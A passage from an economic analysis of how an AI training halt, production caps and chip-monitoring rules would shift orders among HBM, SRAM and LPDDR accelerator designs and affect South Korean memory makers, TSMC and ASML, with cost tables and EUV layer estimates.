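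A freeze would also remove one of the main reasons computing power gets cheaper. In the earlier projection for a broad halt with inference growing 2.5-fold, falling computing prices keep the first-year rise in spending to about 12%. Without them, the same orders would cost 46% more than the previous year's, although higher prices would deter some buyers. The full effect would take a year or two to appear because new chips designed before the halt would still be reaching the market.

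New designs might still sell if they were easier to monitor. Scher and colleagues want chips to have tamper-resistant features that let inspectors remotely check how owners use the chips. They think these features will take two to five more years to develop. If the agreement then required owners to replace older chips, suppliers would get replacement orders well before those chips wore out. But Scher and colleagues hope to add the features to existing chips instead, which they think might take one to two years.

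### Limiting runs, clusters or production

Governments could limit training runs, the size of clusters or the number of chips that factories make. The table gives the likely effect of each rule on its own.

| Rule | Products it would favour | Suppliers it would hurt most |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training runs | Inference chips with plenty of HBM, in racks with fast internal links | Makers of networks for very large clusters |
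| Limit on a cluster's computing power | Chips like the H20, with much HBM and little computing power | Nvidia, whose fastest GPUs use up the allowance soonest |
| Limit on a cluster's computing power and memory | Chips with the H100's proportions, and SRAM chips for small models | HBM makers |
| Cap on production, in H100-equivalents | Chips with much HBM for their computing power | TSMC and other makers of logic |
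| Cap on production, in number of chips | The largest and most expensive GPUs | Makers of small, cheap accelerators |

The two rows on clusters assume a binding limit on size. The MIRI draft would only require larger clusters to be monitored, so the effects would be much weaker.

A limit on computing power would favor chips with a lot of HBM, such as the H20. Roughly 100 H20s have the same computing power as 16 H100s, but they carry about 9,600 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 1,280 for the H100s. The memory limit would reduce the number of H20s allowed to 13.

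A production cap would shift the mix in a similar way if governments counted computing power. A cap of one million H100-equivalents would allow about 113,000 Rubin chips or 392,000 TPU 8i chips. Both chips have 288 gigabytes of HBM, so factories would need about 3.5 times as much HBM if they made only the 8i. If governments capped the number of chips instead, HBM sales would be the same whichever chip was made, and makers would have a strong incentive to put as much logic as possible into each one.

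The MIRI draft would let the United States and China jointly cap annual chip production. The cap would aim to allow for the replacement of ageing chips and "modest expansion for approved applications", but the draft gives no figure and does not say how to count chips. As an illustration, suppose the world's stock is 100 units, a fifth of it needs replacing each year, and the cap allows 10% growth. Factories could then make 30 units a year, which is half of the 60 units buyers added in the year before the halt and about a third of the 88 they would order under a broad halt if inference kept growing 2.5-fold. Buyers would have ordered 150 units without a halt, so the broad halt alone would cut orders by 42%, and the cap would increase the cut to 80%.

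The cap could be even tighter in the early years, because most of the world's AI chips are too new to need replacing. If the governments allowed only enough production to replace chips that failed, output might be closer to 10 units than 30.

Suppliers might lose less revenue than these numbers imply. A broad halt without a cap would leave buyers with spare chips and push prices down, but if production were capped at 30 units while demand was 88, buyers would bid prices up. If they spent as much on 30 units as they would have on 88, the price per unit would almost triple and total revenue would not fall. Most of the extra profit would go to whichever companies held the right to produce, and the draft does not say how governments would allocate that right.

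## Would South Korea or Taiwan lose more from the change in mix?

South Korea has more at stake in the change in mix, though it could gain as well as lose. If buyers moved to inference chips like Google's TPU 8i, Korean memory makers would do slightly better than TSMC in a halt. If buyers moved to SRAM chips, Korean firms would lose HBM sales and probably have to sell their ordinary memory for less. Taiwan's results would vary less because TSMC makes the logic for most of the designs buyers might choose, though its packaging business is vulnerable. In a broad halt, the fall in total orders would cost both countries more than the change in mix.

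### Where the money for an accelerator goes

An Nvidia B200 costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. HBM accounts for $2,900 of that and advanced packaging for $1,100. The two logic dies make up less than 15% of the total. These figures cover the accelerator module and exclude servers, networking and Nvidia's research.

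Logic costs so little because one wafer holds dozens of dies. Epoch AI assumes a wafer costs $17,000 and about 60% of these very large dies work. With 64 dies on a wafer, each working die costs about $440.

Most of the remaining cost probably comes from packages that fail their final test, because nobody can recover the memory and logic inside them. If a fifth of packages failed, Nvidia would have to buy a quarter more HBM than it shipped. Memory makers would then receive about $3,600 for each working B200, or 57% of its cost.

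Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon's AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024. At the extremes of the cost ranges, the 2025 share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%. Packaging made up 15%, logic 13% and other parts 10%. Most of the memory spending went to South Korean companies, and most of the spending on logic and packaging went to TSMC.

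The table compares the B200 with two hypothetical designs that have the same amount of logic. The SRAM design keeps all its data on the logic dies. The LPDDR design has 400 gigabytes of memory at an assumed $5 per gigabyte, a third of the HBM price in the B200 estimate. The costs of packaging and other parts for these two designs are guesses.

| | B200 (HBM) | SRAM design | LPDDR design |
|---|---|---|---|
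| Memory | $2,900 | – | $2,000 |
| Logic dies | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | $100 | $100 |
| Failed packages and other parts | $1,500 | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $6,400 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| Memory's share | 45% | 0% | 57% |

Memory makers would earn nothing from the SRAM design, but they would get a larger share of the LPDDR design's cost than of the B200's. If LPDDR cost more than $7.25 per gigabyte, they would also earn more dollars from it than from the B200. South Korea could therefore still earn revenue from a design that avoids HBM.

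The SRAM design looks cheap only because each chip holds so little memory. If a $440 die held 500 megabytes, as one of Nvidia's Groq chips does, a gigabyte of SRAM would cost about $880, nearly 60 times as much as a gigabyte of HBM. Operators who put large models entirely in SRAM would therefore create far more business for the factory that makes the dies.

### When more HBM per chip makes up for fewer chips

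Google's TPU 8i has 28.5 gigabytes of HBM per petaflop of computing power, compared with 17.1 for its training chip, the 8t. If all purchases moved from the 8t's proportions to the 8i's, HBM orders would fall only if buyers cut the computing power they bought by more than 40%:

1 − 17.1 ÷ 28.5 = 0.40

The break-even is lower if some buyers already use chips like the 8i, because fewer of them have a switch left to make.

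| Computing power already in 8i-type chips | HBM gained per petaflop by switching the rest | Fall in computing power that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | +66% | 40% |
| A quarter | +43% | 30% |
| Half | +25% | 20% |
| Three quarters | +11% | 10% |

The calculation assumes that every buyer switches, that HBM costs the same per gigabyte on both chips, and that buyers want a fixed amount of peak 4-bit computing power. The last assumption is doubtful for inference, because decode usually depends on memory bandwidth. Both chips have about 33 gigabytes of HBM for each terabyte per second of bandwidth. A buyer who needed a fixed amount of bandwidth would therefore order almost the same amount of HBM either way, and HBM suppliers would have no gain to offset a fall in orders. But that buyer would need 24% fewer chips after switching to the 8i, so TSMC would lose those orders.

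Each 8i carries a third more HBM than an 8t, so the switch favours South Korea over Taiwan however buyers measure their needs. The next table shows projected first-year orders compared with no halt, using the earlier model of demand. The projections assume that buyers start with computing power split evenly between the two chips, move entirely to the 8i, and measure their needs in computing power.

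| Halt and growth of surviving uses | Computing power | Accelerators, for TSMC | HBM, for memory makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 2.5-fold | −7% | +4% | +17% |
| Broad, 2.5-fold | −42% | −35% | −27% |
| Narrow, 1.5-fold | −71% | −67% | −63% |
| Broad, 1.5-fold | −92% | −91% | −90% |

Under a broad halt, the change in mix would preserve 15 percentage points of memory makers' HBM orders if growth is fast, but only two if growth is slow, because buyers would then order so few chips of any kind. The real gain would probably be smaller in every row, since most buyers use the same Nvidia GPU for training and inference and wouldn't need to switch chips.

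### If a quarter of the market needed no HBM

Suppose that chips without HBM supplied a quarter of new computing power. If total computing power stayed the same and the other buyers kept their old proportions, HBM orders would fall by 25%. If they instead moved from an even split to the 8i, the fall would be only 6%. Combined with the 42% fall in orders from a broad halt, the total losses would be 56% and 45%.

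Starting from an even split, chips without HBM would need a 20% share to cancel the gain from the 8i. Whether South Korea gains or loses therefore depends on whether the shift to chips without HBM is large enough to offset the shift to chips with more of it. A 20% share in the first year looks unlikely outside China, because Google is already promoting the idea of an inference chip with more HBM and Nvidia has dropped its prefill chip without HBM from its roadmap.

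The effect in dollars depends on which chip replaces the B200. In the table below, buyers who would have bought 100 B200s replace 25 of them with chips of one of the hypothetical designs. The 100 B200s would have brought memory makers $290,000 and TSMC $200,000. The table counts all memory as South Korean, although Micron, an American company, makes some of it, and leaves out failed packages and ordinary packaging.

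| Replacement for 25 of 100 B200s | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM design, made by TSMC | −$72,500 (−25%) | −$27,500 (−14%) |
| SRAM design, made by Samsung | −$50,000 (−17%) | −$50,000 (−25%) |
| LPDDR design, memory at $5 per GB | −$22,500 (−8%) | −$27,500 (−14%) |
| LPDDR design, memory at $15 per GB | +$77,500 (+27%) | −$27,500 (−14%) |

South Korea clearly loses more than Taiwan only in the first row. Nvidia's Groq chip belongs in the second row because Samsung makes it. Taiwan loses packaging revenue in every row. The table assumes that memory prices stay the same, but South Korea's larger risk is that they would fall.

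### Results built on high prices

High memory prices have made South Korea's chip companies very profitable. SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.4 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 (Xinhua, *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom*, 2026). Samsung's chip division earned 106.5 trillion won, almost all of Samsung's profit (Xinhua, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*, 2026). Taiwan's TSMC earned NT$763 billion after tax in the same quarter (黃, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, 2026).

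| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating profit as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | $78bn | 328% | 80% |
| Samsung's chip division | $110bn | 427% (memory only) | 72% |
| TSMC | $47bn | 41% | 59% |

박 reports in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (2026) that Samsung's memory revenue alone was 140.7 trillion won. Much of the growth at both Korean companies came from higher prices. SK Hynix expects worldwide DRAM sales volume to grow by only about a quarter this year, yet its own revenue more than quadrupled. A return to 2025 prices would therefore erase most of the increase in revenue, even if the companies sold just as many chips.

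HBM is probably a smaller part of these sales than its prominence suggests. Epoch AI reports that it made up about 30% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth, but conventional memory has become much more expensive since then. Epoch AI estimates the whole HBM market at $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Even if that had tripled by the third quarter of 2026 and the two Korean companies had supplied all of it, HBM would have been about 18% of their combined memory revenue of roughly $184 billion.

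The HBM business is still growing quickly. S&P Global (2026) reported after second-quarter results that Samsung's HBM4 sales would triple in the next quarter. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that HBM4 should overtake the previous generation at SK Hynix in the fourth quarter.

### HBM against ordinary memory

HBM sells for more per gigabyte than conventional DRAM, but in 2026 it seems to be less profitable. On its October earnings call, SK Hynix said it had agreed higher HBM prices for 2027 with its main customers and expected the gap in profitability between HBM and conventional DRAM to narrow considerably (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, 2026). Higher HBM prices would narrow the gap only if HBM currently earns less. Li says in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (2026) that the surge in the price of DDR5, the standard server memory, gives SK Hynix leverage to charge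 more for HBM4. Neither company publishes separate margins for the two products.

DDR5 can earn more per wafer than HBM despite its lower price per gigabyte, because HBM uses more wafers per gigabyte, partly due to its larger dies. If HBM used three times as many, it would bring in as much per wafer at $15 per gigabyte as DDR5 would at $5. If DDR5 sold for more than $5, with HBM still at $15, a manufacturer would earn more from DDR5, even before counting the extra cost of stacking HBM.

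Korean companies could respond to a fall in HBM orders by making more DDR5. One company could do this without much harm, but if all of them did it at once, the extra supply would push down the high DDR5 prices that made the switch attractive.

In a simple illustration, HBM takes up 25 of every 100 DRAM wafers and brings in 20% of DRAM revenue. Buyers then move to SRAM chips and HBM orders fall by 25%. Manufacturers switch the spare wafers to conventional DRAM, and its price falls by 2% for each 1% of extra supply.

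| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for HBM | 25 | 18.75 |
| Wafers for conventional DRAM | 75 | 81.25 |
| HBM revenue | 20 | 15 |
| Conventional DRAM revenue | 80 | 72 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 87 |

Manufacturers lose 8 points of revenue from lower conventional DRAM prices and 5 points on HBM. How far prices would fall is a guess. If they fell by only 1% for each 1% of extra supply, conventional revenue would hardly change and the total loss would be close to 6 points. Manufacturers could also leave some wafers idle to hold prices up, but an idle factory costs nearly as much to own as a running one.

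A move from HBM to LPDDR would do less damage. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per gigabyte as conventional memory, the 192 gigabytes in a B200 use as many wafers as 576 gigabytes of LPDDR. A replacement card with 400 gigabytes would use about 70% of the wafers freed by dropping the HBM. A card with 576 gigabytes or more would leave none spare, so memory prices might not fall at all.

Chinese competition would make a glut worse for South Korea. According to 박, TechInsights executives told a seminar in Seoul that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, had about 30% of the Chinese DRAM market and almost none of the North American one. They expected most of its new capacity to go to DDR and LPDDR rather than HBM. Korean companies that left HBM would therefore compete more directly with CXMT, their cheapest competitor. The executives saw the Chinese expansion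 as a reason for Samsung and SK Hynix to make more HBM, but a halt could prevent them from doing so.

CXMT may not be able to take Samsung's and SK Hynix's best customers soon. Lee (2026), in *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to benefit further from AI memory bottleneck*, quotes Sanjeev Rana of the brokerage CLSA, who does not expect direct competition in the near term because Chinese memory is slower and less power-efficient. But he says the two Korean companies can meet only 60% of customers' demand, which leaves an opening for Chinese suppliers. The longer the shortage lasts before a halt, the more buyers may have approved Chinese memory by the time the Korean companies need those buyers back.

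A fall in memory prices would affect the whole South Korean economy. Memory made up 34% of the country's exports in the first nine months of 2026, up from 16% in 2025, according to *SK하이닉스, AI '공급의 벽' 첫 제시* (권, 2026). If all memory exports lost 13% of their value, as DRAM does in the illustration, total exports would fall by about 4%. If prices fell enough to undo the gains of 2026, total exports would fall by several times that.

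### What would cushion the fall

Long-term contracts are South Korea's best protection. 董 reports that SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements set a price range and require deposits. Rana expects long-term contracts to cover more than half of both Korean companies' capacity.

SK Hynix describes its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes supply still under negotiation, and customers could walk away from those talks if a halt began. A price range in a contract also offers limited help if its minimum is far below today's prices. And a contract that guarantees SK Hynix a certain amount of business might let the customer take DDR5 instead of HBM, which would protect volume but not mix. The agreements' detailed terms are private.

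The shortage itself may be a larger cushion. SK Hynix says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. If that is accurate, demand could fall by half before the company had to ship less, and the 42% fall in a broad halt with fast growth would mostly reduce the backlog of unmet orders. By Rana's figure, overall memory demand could fall by 40% before it dropped below supply. These figures may exaggerate real demand, because buyers in a shortage often order more than they need to try to get enough. Those extra orders would disappear first. New factories would also add supply during the halt.

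High margins would keep the companies profitable through a severe fall in revenue. SK Hynix had costs of about 21 trillion won in the third quarter. If its revenue halved and its costs stayed the same, its operating profit would still be 59% of revenue. It also had 98.7 trillion won more in cash than in debt. The danger is greater for factories not yet built. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won on four memory plants in the south-west of the country, and TechInsights says new capacity takes at least three years to build. A halt could come after the companies had spent much of the money but before the plants had earned any of it back.

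Both companies could also sell other kinds of memory to inference customers. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix looks beyond HBM as inference workloads diversify*, reports that SK Hynix is developing DRAM that sits directly on top of a GPU or TPU, and custom HBM with some of the customer's own circuits in the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of each stack. These products would tie customers more closely to one supplier. They are not yet a large source of income, and the MIRI draft's restrictions on chip research could stop their development.

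Buyers are already changing the mix within HBM. Some large customers plan to use stacks with 8 layers of memory rather than 12. With the same dies, each stack would hold a third less, but SK Hynix says denser dies will offset much of the loss. If each die held a third more, the 8-layer stack would hold only 11% less than a 12-layer stack does now. Customers who still wanted the same total capacity would buy more stacks, each with its own base die and assembly work, so lower-capacity stacks are not always bad for the company that makes them.

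Unlike SK Hynix, Samsung has a foundry business that makes logic chips for other companies, but it is far too small to make up for a fall in memory. Samsung's chip division had 6.4 trillion won of revenue from everything other than memory in the third quarter, less than the roughly 7 trillion won it would lose if memory revenue fell 5%. 박 also reports that the foundry's results improved partly because it made more base dies for HBM, and it would lose some of that work if HBM orders fell.

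Cheaper memory might help Samsung's mobile and network business a little. That business lost 600 billion won in the quarter, while memory costs were rising for every phone maker, and lower costs could return it to profit. But the chip division earns more than 600 billion won a day.

### Taiwan sells to every kind of buyer

TSMC can make the logic for GPUs, custom chips and phone processors in the same factories, with different photomasks but the same machines, so a shift in demand among them does it little harm. In 2025, the four large American designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's HBM but only about 10% of its leading-edge logic capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined.

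Logic and packaging for those designers' chips cost roughly $15 billion in 2025, or about 12% of TSMC's revenue, if the fourth quarter's proportions held all year. The figure excludes networking chips and the general-purpose processors that run beside accelerators, though demand for both also depends on AI spending.

TSMC's dependence on AI has since grown. The table gives each node's share of wafer revenue and each customer type's share of total revenue. The 2025 figures come from TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). High-performance computing includes accelerators, server and PC processors, and networking chips.

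| | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | – | 8% |
| 3 nm | 28% | 33% |
| 5 nm | 35% | 28% |
| 7 nm | 14% | 10% |
| Older nodes | 23% | 21% |
| High-performance computing | 55% | 68% |
| Smartphones | 32% | 21% |

TSMC's high-performance computing revenue grew from about $19 billion to $32 billion over those three quarters, while its other revenue stayed at about $15 billion. A fall in total AI orders would therefore hurt Taiwan badly, though a change in the mix of designs would matter little.

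Orders from phone makers could not make up for a large drop in TSMC's high-performance computing revenue. If that revenue fell by 10%, or about $3.2 billion a quarter, TSMC's smartphone revenue would have to grow by about a third to offset the loss. Cheaper memory would help phone makers sell more phones, but IDC's forecasts give little reason to expect a recovery of that size.

### Packaging has fewer other uses

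TSMC's main loss would be in advanced packaging if buyers moved away from HBM. Each extra HBM stack needs a larger CoWoS wiring layer, while a chip with SRAM or LPDDR can often use an ordinary substrate. TSMC could still sell CoWoS for products that join several logic dies, but the four AI designers used about 87% of its CoWoS capacity in 2025, so other customers would have to buy far more to replace them.

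TSMC said in late 2025 that advanced packaging was approaching 10% of revenue, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. If chips without HBM replaced a quarter of the AI designers' packaging orders, TSMC would lose about 2% of its revenue. Even losing all of those orders would cost it less than 9% of its revenue.

TSMC has been expanding its advanced packaging capacity, known as CoWoS, to meet rising demand. Epoch AI cites estimates that this capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and would reach 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026. At the $12,000 to $17,000 Epoch AI assumes for each packaging wafer, 100,000 wafers a month would bring in $3.6 billion to $5.1 billion a quarter, or 8 to 11% of TSMC's latest quarterly revenue. If a halt reduced demand for this packaging, TSMC would still have to pay for the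 underused lines.

More HBM per chip would help fill those lines. Epoch AI allows a square 11 millimetres wide for each stack, so going from the 8t's six stacks to the 8i's eight would add about 240 square millimetres to each package. TSMC would then fit fewer packages on each wafer and sell more packaging wafers for the same number of accelerators. The memory makers would gain more from the switch, but Taiwan would also benefit.

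If South Korea's SK Hynix sold fewer HBM4 stacks, Taiwan would also lose revenue, because TSMC makes the base dies for them. Those dies bring in little compared with GPUs.

### Older nodes and Samsung

TSMC would lose little revenue if some chips moved from 3 nanometres to 5. A designer who kept the same number of transistors would need a larger die, and TSMC would earn 4 to 16% more for it, by the two estimates of transistor cost given earlier. If the designer instead kept the same die area and accepted less computing power, which could work for a decode chip, TSMC would earn 12 to 26% less. If a tenth of its 3-nanometre work moved in this second way, TSMC's total wafer revenue would fall by less than 1%.

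The cost would come more from underused new factories. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, fell from 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026 to 66.4% in the third. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to larger shipments of 2-nanometre chips. New processes usually become more profitable as production grows, so profitability at the newest factories would take longer to improve if inference customers stayed at 5 nanometres.

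TSMC also lacks the capacity to move much of its production to much older nodes. Its 2-, 3- and 5-nanometre processes bring in 69% of its wafer revenue. Its 16- and 20-nanometre processes brought in only 6% at the end of 2025, and its 28-nanometre process another 6%. Moving even a tenth of the newest work back to 16 nanometres would require a large expansion of 16-nanometre capacity, because each chip would take up much more of a wafer.

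TSMC would lose all the revenue from any orders that went to Samsung. 박 reports that Samsung has won 2-nanometre orders from computing customers, including large cloud companies. If Samsung took work worth 5% of TSMC's revenue, about $2.3 billion a quarter, its non-memory chip sales would rise by roughly half. That gain would equal only a little over 1% of the two Korean companies' combined memory revenue. Taiwan could therefore lose a noticeable amount of business to South Korea, but that business would offset little of what South Korea might lose in memory.

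## How would the change in mix reach Dutch and Japanese suppliers?

The change in mix would probably hurt most Dutch and Japanese suppliers less than South Korea's memory makers, because much of the machinery and materials they sell to chipmakers works for several kinds of chip. Firms whose tools stack memory dies would lose sales if buyers moved away from HBM, while a move to chips with more SRAM could raise sales of ASML's lithography machines. A fall in total chip orders is a bigger danger to machine makers than the change in mix, because chipmakers buy most new machines to expand.

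### What each kind of chip consumes

Every chip starts on a silicon wafer and goes through a cycle of steps. Lithography projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating (photoresist), etching cuts the pattern into the wafer, and deposition adds thin films. A factory repeats the cycle dozens of times, then tests the wafer, grinds it thinner and cuts it into dies. The table gives typical needs for each kind of chip and, separately, for packaging.

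| | Lithography | Deposition and etch | Grinding and bonding | Testing | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 4 to 6 EUV layers, on many wafers | High, including deep holes for vertical wiring | Very high | High, before and after stacking | Many wafers, photoresist, filler between dies |
| Leading-edge logic | 10 to almost 30 EUV layers | High | Low, unless dies are stacked | High for large AI dies | EUV photoresist, EUV masks |
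| Older-node logic | Little or no EUV | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Conventional photoresist |
| Conventional DRAM | 4 to 6 EUV layers | High | Low | Moderate | Wafers, photoresist |
| Flash | No EUV | Very high | Moderate and rising | Moderate | Wafers, etching gases |
| Packaging | Coarse patterns only | Low to moderate | High | High for finished packages | Substrates, insulating film |

HBM and conventional DRAM need much the same machines until the memory cells are complete. The HBM maker then fills deep holes in each wafer with copper, grinds the wafer to a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, and bonds the dies on top of each other. A supplier's exposure to HBM therefore depends heavily on whether its tools are used before or after the cells are complete.

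### Why machine makers have more to lose than material makers

A chipmaker uses photoresist on every wafer but buys a scanner, the machine that projects the patterns, mainly when it wants to make more wafers. Suppose an HBM maker processes 100 wafers a day and has ordered machines to reach 150. Buyers then shift to chips without HBM, and orders for its HBM end up 25% below the plan.

| | Original plan | After the shift | Change |
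|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a day | 150 | 112.5 | −25% |
| Materials, in wafers' worth | 150 | 112.5 | −25% |
| New capacity to equip | 50 | 12.5 | −75% |

Material suppliers lose a quarter of their expected sales, and machine makers lose three quarters. The machine makers would lose less if the chipmaker had been growing faster, and they would lose all their expected sales if orders had fallen by a third.

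The same arithmetic applies to the volume effect. In the earlier model of a broad halt with inference growing 2.5-fold, spending on AI chips rises by about 12% in the first year, compared with about 92% without a halt. If factory capacity had to grow in line with spending, chipmakers would need 87% less new capacity for AI chips than without a halt, although orders for computing power would be only 42% lower. The actual reduction in new capacity would be smaller, because factories cannot meet current demand as the projection assumes they can, and chipmakers would still want some machines to work through their backlog.

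### ASML sells to both sides

ASML's customers for new machines are split almost evenly between makers of logic chips and makers of memory chips. ASML (2026) reported €6.6 billion of system sales for the second quarter of 2026, with €3.8 billion from EUV machines and €2.8 billion from everything else, mostly older lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light. The table compares that quarter with the first quarter of 2026 (Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*) and the third quarter of 2025 (AllMind's *Q3 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call*).

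| Share of system sales | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 65% | 49% | 51% |
| Memory | 35% | 51% | 49% |
| EUV | 38% | 66% | 58% |
| Older lithography and other machines | 62% | 34% | 42% |

Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, memory makers' purchases rose from about €2.0 billion to €3.2 billion, while logic makers' purchases fell slightly. ASML expects its memory sales to grow by more than 75% in 2026 and its advanced logic sales by more than 25%. In the third quarter of 2026, EUV made up 49% of sales, according to AiSeek's *ASML's third-quarter sales hit a record €11.7 billion, up 55%* (2026). The 49% is almost certainly a share of system sales, since AiSeek's year-earlier figure of 38% matches the system share in the table. EUV sales would then be about €4.1 billion, roughly double the year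 before.

ASML does not separate HBM from other memory in these figures, so we can only guess at its exposure to HBM. If HBM accounted for 25 to 40% of memory makers' purchases, it brought ASML €0.8 billion to €1.3 billion in the second quarter. A 75% fall in purchases for HBM, as in the example above, would cut ASML's system sales by 9 to 15%.

ASML could probably resell much of that capacity, because the same EUV machine can print logic or DRAM. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026) reports that ASML's planned supply will not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. The company expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85 machines, and is working towards another 30% in 2028, to about 110. In Earnings Whispers' *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, chief executive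 Christophe Fouquet says even this will not be enough, and that some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030. If HBM makers gave up their places in the queue, other chipmakers would take many of them. A broad halt would shorten the whole queue, and ASML lists cancelled and delayed orders among its risks.

Service and upgrades give ASML some protection. They brought in €3.3 billion of its €11.7 billion in third-quarter sales. Factories need service for as long as they run, but the recent growth came mainly from upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers. A chipmaker with spare capacity would have little reason to buy them.

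ASML also has a stake in Mistral, a French developer of AI models. A revaluation of that stake accounted for €500 million of ASML's €5 billion third-quarter profit, and a training-only halt would probably reverse some of that gain.

### Logic needs more EUV per wafer, HBM needs more wafers

An EUV layer is one pattern that an EUV machine prints across the whole wafer. TrendForce reports that Samsung uses 20 EUV layers in its 3-nanometre process and in the high 20s at 2 nanometres, with more than 30 expected at 1.4. A 2021 presentation on EUV Litho gives about three layers for the first 7-nanometre process with EUV and more than ten at 5 nanometres. TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers* reports four layers in SK Hynix's 1b generation of DRAM and at least five in the next, 1c.

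The number of machines a factory needs each month is the number of wafers times the number of layers, divided by the exposures each machine can make. ASML's current EUV machine is rated at 230 wafers an hour. The table assumes that it averages half that rate, which gives about 83,000 exposures a month.

| Process | EUV layers | EUV machines for 10,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, 12 nm and older | 0 | 0 |
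| Logic, 7 nm with EUV | 3 | 0.4 |
| Logic, 5 nm | 10 | 1.2 |
| Logic, 3 nm | 20 | 2.4 |
| Logic, 2 nm | 28 | 3.4 |
| DRAM, 1b | 4 | 0.5 |
| DRAM, 1c | 6 | 0.7 |

Real machines may run slower than half speed. Chen's *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* uses the same relationship in reverse to estimate real throughput from an SK Hynix order for about 40 machines. At half speed, 40 machines could print six layers on about 550,000 wafers a month. Chen notes that such an order would normally accompany a huge factory expansion, which SK Hynix had not announced. If real machines are slower, every process in the table needs more of them, but the ratios between processes stay the same.

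A 3-nanometre logic wafer needs five times as many EUV exposures as a 1b DRAM wafer. But an accelerator uses far more DRAM wafer area than logic wafer area, so its HBM needs about as much EUV exposure as its processor. For logic, the next table uses Epoch AI's assumption of 64 large dies per wafer, of which 60% are good. For memory, it assumes 3 gigabytes per die, 420 good dies per wafer and four EUV layers.

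| EUV exposures per accelerator | Logic | HBM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200, two dies with 10 layers each, 192 GB | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.13 |
| Nvidia Rubin, two dies with 20 layers each, 288 GB | 1.04 | 0.91 | 1.96 |

An exposure here means one layer on one whole wafer, and the totals leave out smaller dies. On these estimates, ASML could gain about as much from memory as from logic. Adding a third more HBM to each accelerator, as Google did with its inference chip, would raise EUV work by about 15%. Replacing a B200's HBM with 400 gigabytes of LPDDR, which takes about 70% as many wafers as the HBM, would lower EUV work by about 16%.

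### SRAM could mean more EUV

The effect on ASML would depend on how many SRAM chips buyers needed. If a buyer replaced each B200 with one SRAM chip that had the same two logic dies, EUV work would fall by more than half, because the SRAM chip would need no HBM. EUV work would rise if each B200 were replaced with more than about two SRAM chips.

Keeping large models entirely in SRAM would take far more EUV work than keeping them in HBM. If a large 5-nanometre die holds 500 megabytes, each gigabyte of SRAM needs roughly 160 times as much EUV work as a gigabyte of HBM. Nvidia's LPX rack is a more realistic case because it works beside GPUs. If each of its 256 Groq chips is such a die, pairing an LPX rack with a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs adds about 47% to the EUV work needed for the GPU rack alone. EUV demand would still fall if the pairing were fast enough to let an operator buy a third fewer GPU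 racks. Samsung makes the Groq chip rather than TSMC, but this makes little difference to ASML because both companies buy its machines.

SRAM cells take up the same area at 5 and 3 nanometres, but storing the same amount of data takes about twice as many EUV exposures at 3 nanometres as at 5. SRAM is also cheaper to make at 5 nanometres, so a designer free to choose the node would avoid some of those exposures by using the older one.

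Moving logic to older nodes would reduce EUV work more consistently. According to the scaling figures in *Defying Moore*, the same circuit takes up 57% more area at 5 nanometres than at 3. Each wafer needs half as many EUV layers, however, so EUV work for that circuit would fall by about 21%. Moving the circuit from 3 nanometres to 7 nanometres with EUV would cut that work by 57%, and moving it to 12 would eliminate it. If the designer kept the die the same size and accepted less computing power, moving from 3 to 5 nanometres would halve the EUV work.

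ASML would recover some of the loss by selling older types of machine. It expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners, its most advanced non-EUV type, in 2026. In its July results, ASML said customers were still adding capacity at 5 and 4 nanometres as well as at 3, to make the range of chips that AI products use. It could therefore sell to a market that stayed one generation behind the leading edge, though that market would need fewer EUV machines per wafer.

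SemiAnalysis defines lithography intensity as lithography's share of the cost of a factory's wafer-processing tools. Flash memory lowers that share, while EUV-heavy logic raises it, which benefits ASML relative to companies that make deposition and etching tools.

### Dutch bonding and deposition firms

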